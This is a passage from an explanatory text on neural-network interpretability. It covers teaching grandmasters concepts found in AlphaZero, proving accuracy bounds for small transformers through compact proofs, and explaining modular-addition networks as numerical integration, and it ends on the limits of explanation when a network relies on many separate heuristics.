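The methods so far work best when a network's concept is close to one people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to teach people new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

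AlphaZero considers many continuations before choosing a move. The researchers assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and that a direction in its activations represents that concept. They looked for directions with few non-zero entries along which the preferred continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, or lower at every step if the plan was to avoid something.

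They then removed most of the candidates with two tests:

- To be teachable, a concept had to help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The researchers trained this student on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
- To be novel, a concept had to be easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of what was left.

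About 18 out of every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
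| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left the black king more exposed, which let White sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

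The results suggest that people can learn something from a network's concepts, but the experiment was small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The researchers found that the student network learned much more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random AlphaZero positions, but they didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters. We therefore can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just became more familiar with AlphaZero's style. The later puzzles may also have been easier.

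One concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material, seems not to have transferred. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

This approach makes a concept usable without necessarily putting it into words. A grandmaster may learn to anticipate AlphaZero's moves without being able to state the rule behind them, so the approach meets only half of the definition of legibility. It also requires a student expert enough to generalise from four examples.

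### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

A person can find an explanation convincing even if it is wrong or leaves out most of what the network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, by which an explanation is better if it lets one prove a higher minimum accuracy for the network with less calculation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied this standard to networks trained on groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the standard as a way to assess both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

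Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation of how they work is short. Each network attends mainly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4.

| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
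| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The 95.3% guarantee relies on how a transformer of this design mixes contributions from the numbers in its input. If the transformer is right on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that combine them, so checking the simpler lists avoids nearly all of the work.

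The shortest proof uses the fact that the network gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. It treats each of those numbers as if it interfered with the network's answer as much as the worst of them, which avoids checking them one by one. The network's true accuracy is still about 99.9%, so the drop in proven accuracy to 70.2% measures what the short explanation fails to account for.

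Better understanding can raise the guarantee without making the proof longer. One version of the short proof assumed that two parts of the calculation could be at their worst independently of each other. The researchers raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of calculation, by using the fact that one part hardly varies with one of its inputs. Other short proofs replace the network's attention with an approximation that depends only on a number's size. Networks whose real attention was closer to this approximation tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same type.

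The main obstacle is that a proof must allow for the worst possible combination of small errors, even when the errors cancel in practice. If researchers approximate several tables of weights separately, this worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel, which would be a serious problem in networks with many layers. They also say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, so researchers still have to find an explanation before a proof can show how good it is.

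*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to the least understood part of the pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had shown that the neurons double the angle of a midpoint, but had checked this by running every input. The paper explains the step as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles.

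As in the network that He, Wang and colleagues later studied, a neuron with shift φ on its input has a shift of almost exactly 2φ on its output, and the shifts are spread fairly evenly. Adding up the neurons' contributions to the score of answer c therefore approximates an integral over all possible shifts:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score for c, up to a constant factor. To get the pizza's score, one multiplies it by the factor that depends on a − b. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its shift determines where the rectangle stands, and therefore its height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

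The formula also shows how many neurons are enough. If the shifts were evenly spaced, the error would be at most 18% of the highest score with eight neurons, 4% with 16, and 1% with 32. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied had more than 100 neurons for one of its frequencies, but their shifts were unevenly spaced.

This explanation let them bound the error for all inputs in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights, whereas a brute-force check has to go through the layer again for every pair of inputs. They count a bound as meaningful if the guaranteed error is smaller than the average size of the integral, a modest requirement.

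The analysis also led to an explanation of why some pizza networks produce scores closer to those of a clock. For each main frequency, these networks also use one twice as high. Two numbers on opposite sides of the main frequency's circle fall on the same point of the second circle, so the second circle gives a strong signal for pairs where the main one gives none.

### When there is no single concept to find

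All four approaches work best if the network has a compact structure. If it relies on many heuristics instead, a faithful explanation has to list them all.

Consider a hypothetical network that uses 1,000 separate rules, one for each input. The second most common rule applies half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A list of the ten most common rules would explain 39% of the network's answers, and a list of 100 would explain 69%. Explaining every answer would take the full list, unless one law generated all 1,000 rules, in which case stating that law would be enough.

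Changing the basis would not help with such a network, because no order of the inputs would reveal a simple pattern. A sparse autoencoder would still return features, but people would need to interpret more and more of them. Even in the galaxy network trained on volunteers' answers, the 64 most frequently active features captured only about 83% of the variation in the activations. PCA captured about 90% with 64 directions, but most of those directions were harder to interpret.

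Schut and colleagues kept only the AlphaZero concepts that could be taught, so their experiment could succeed even if most of the program's skill consisted of rules that nobody could teach. They do not estimate how much of AlphaZero's play these concepts explain. Building sparse features into a network guarantees a short equation at the end, but the heuristics may move into the layers that compute the features.

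Compact proofs at least reveal when an explanation leaves something out, because any omission lowers the guarantee. For a network made of unrelated rules, the proof would have to check the rules one by one and might be no shorter than trying every input.

How accurate a short explanation seems also depends on the inputs used to test it. "It continues the ellipse" might correctly describe every forecast an orbit network makes for familiar planets, even if the network uses thousands of local rules. The explanation would fail only on unfamiliar orbits, where those rules no longer produce an ellipse. In the vault, an explanation that covered 99% of the network's predictions would be of little use if the other 1% included the cases where someone had tampered with the camera.
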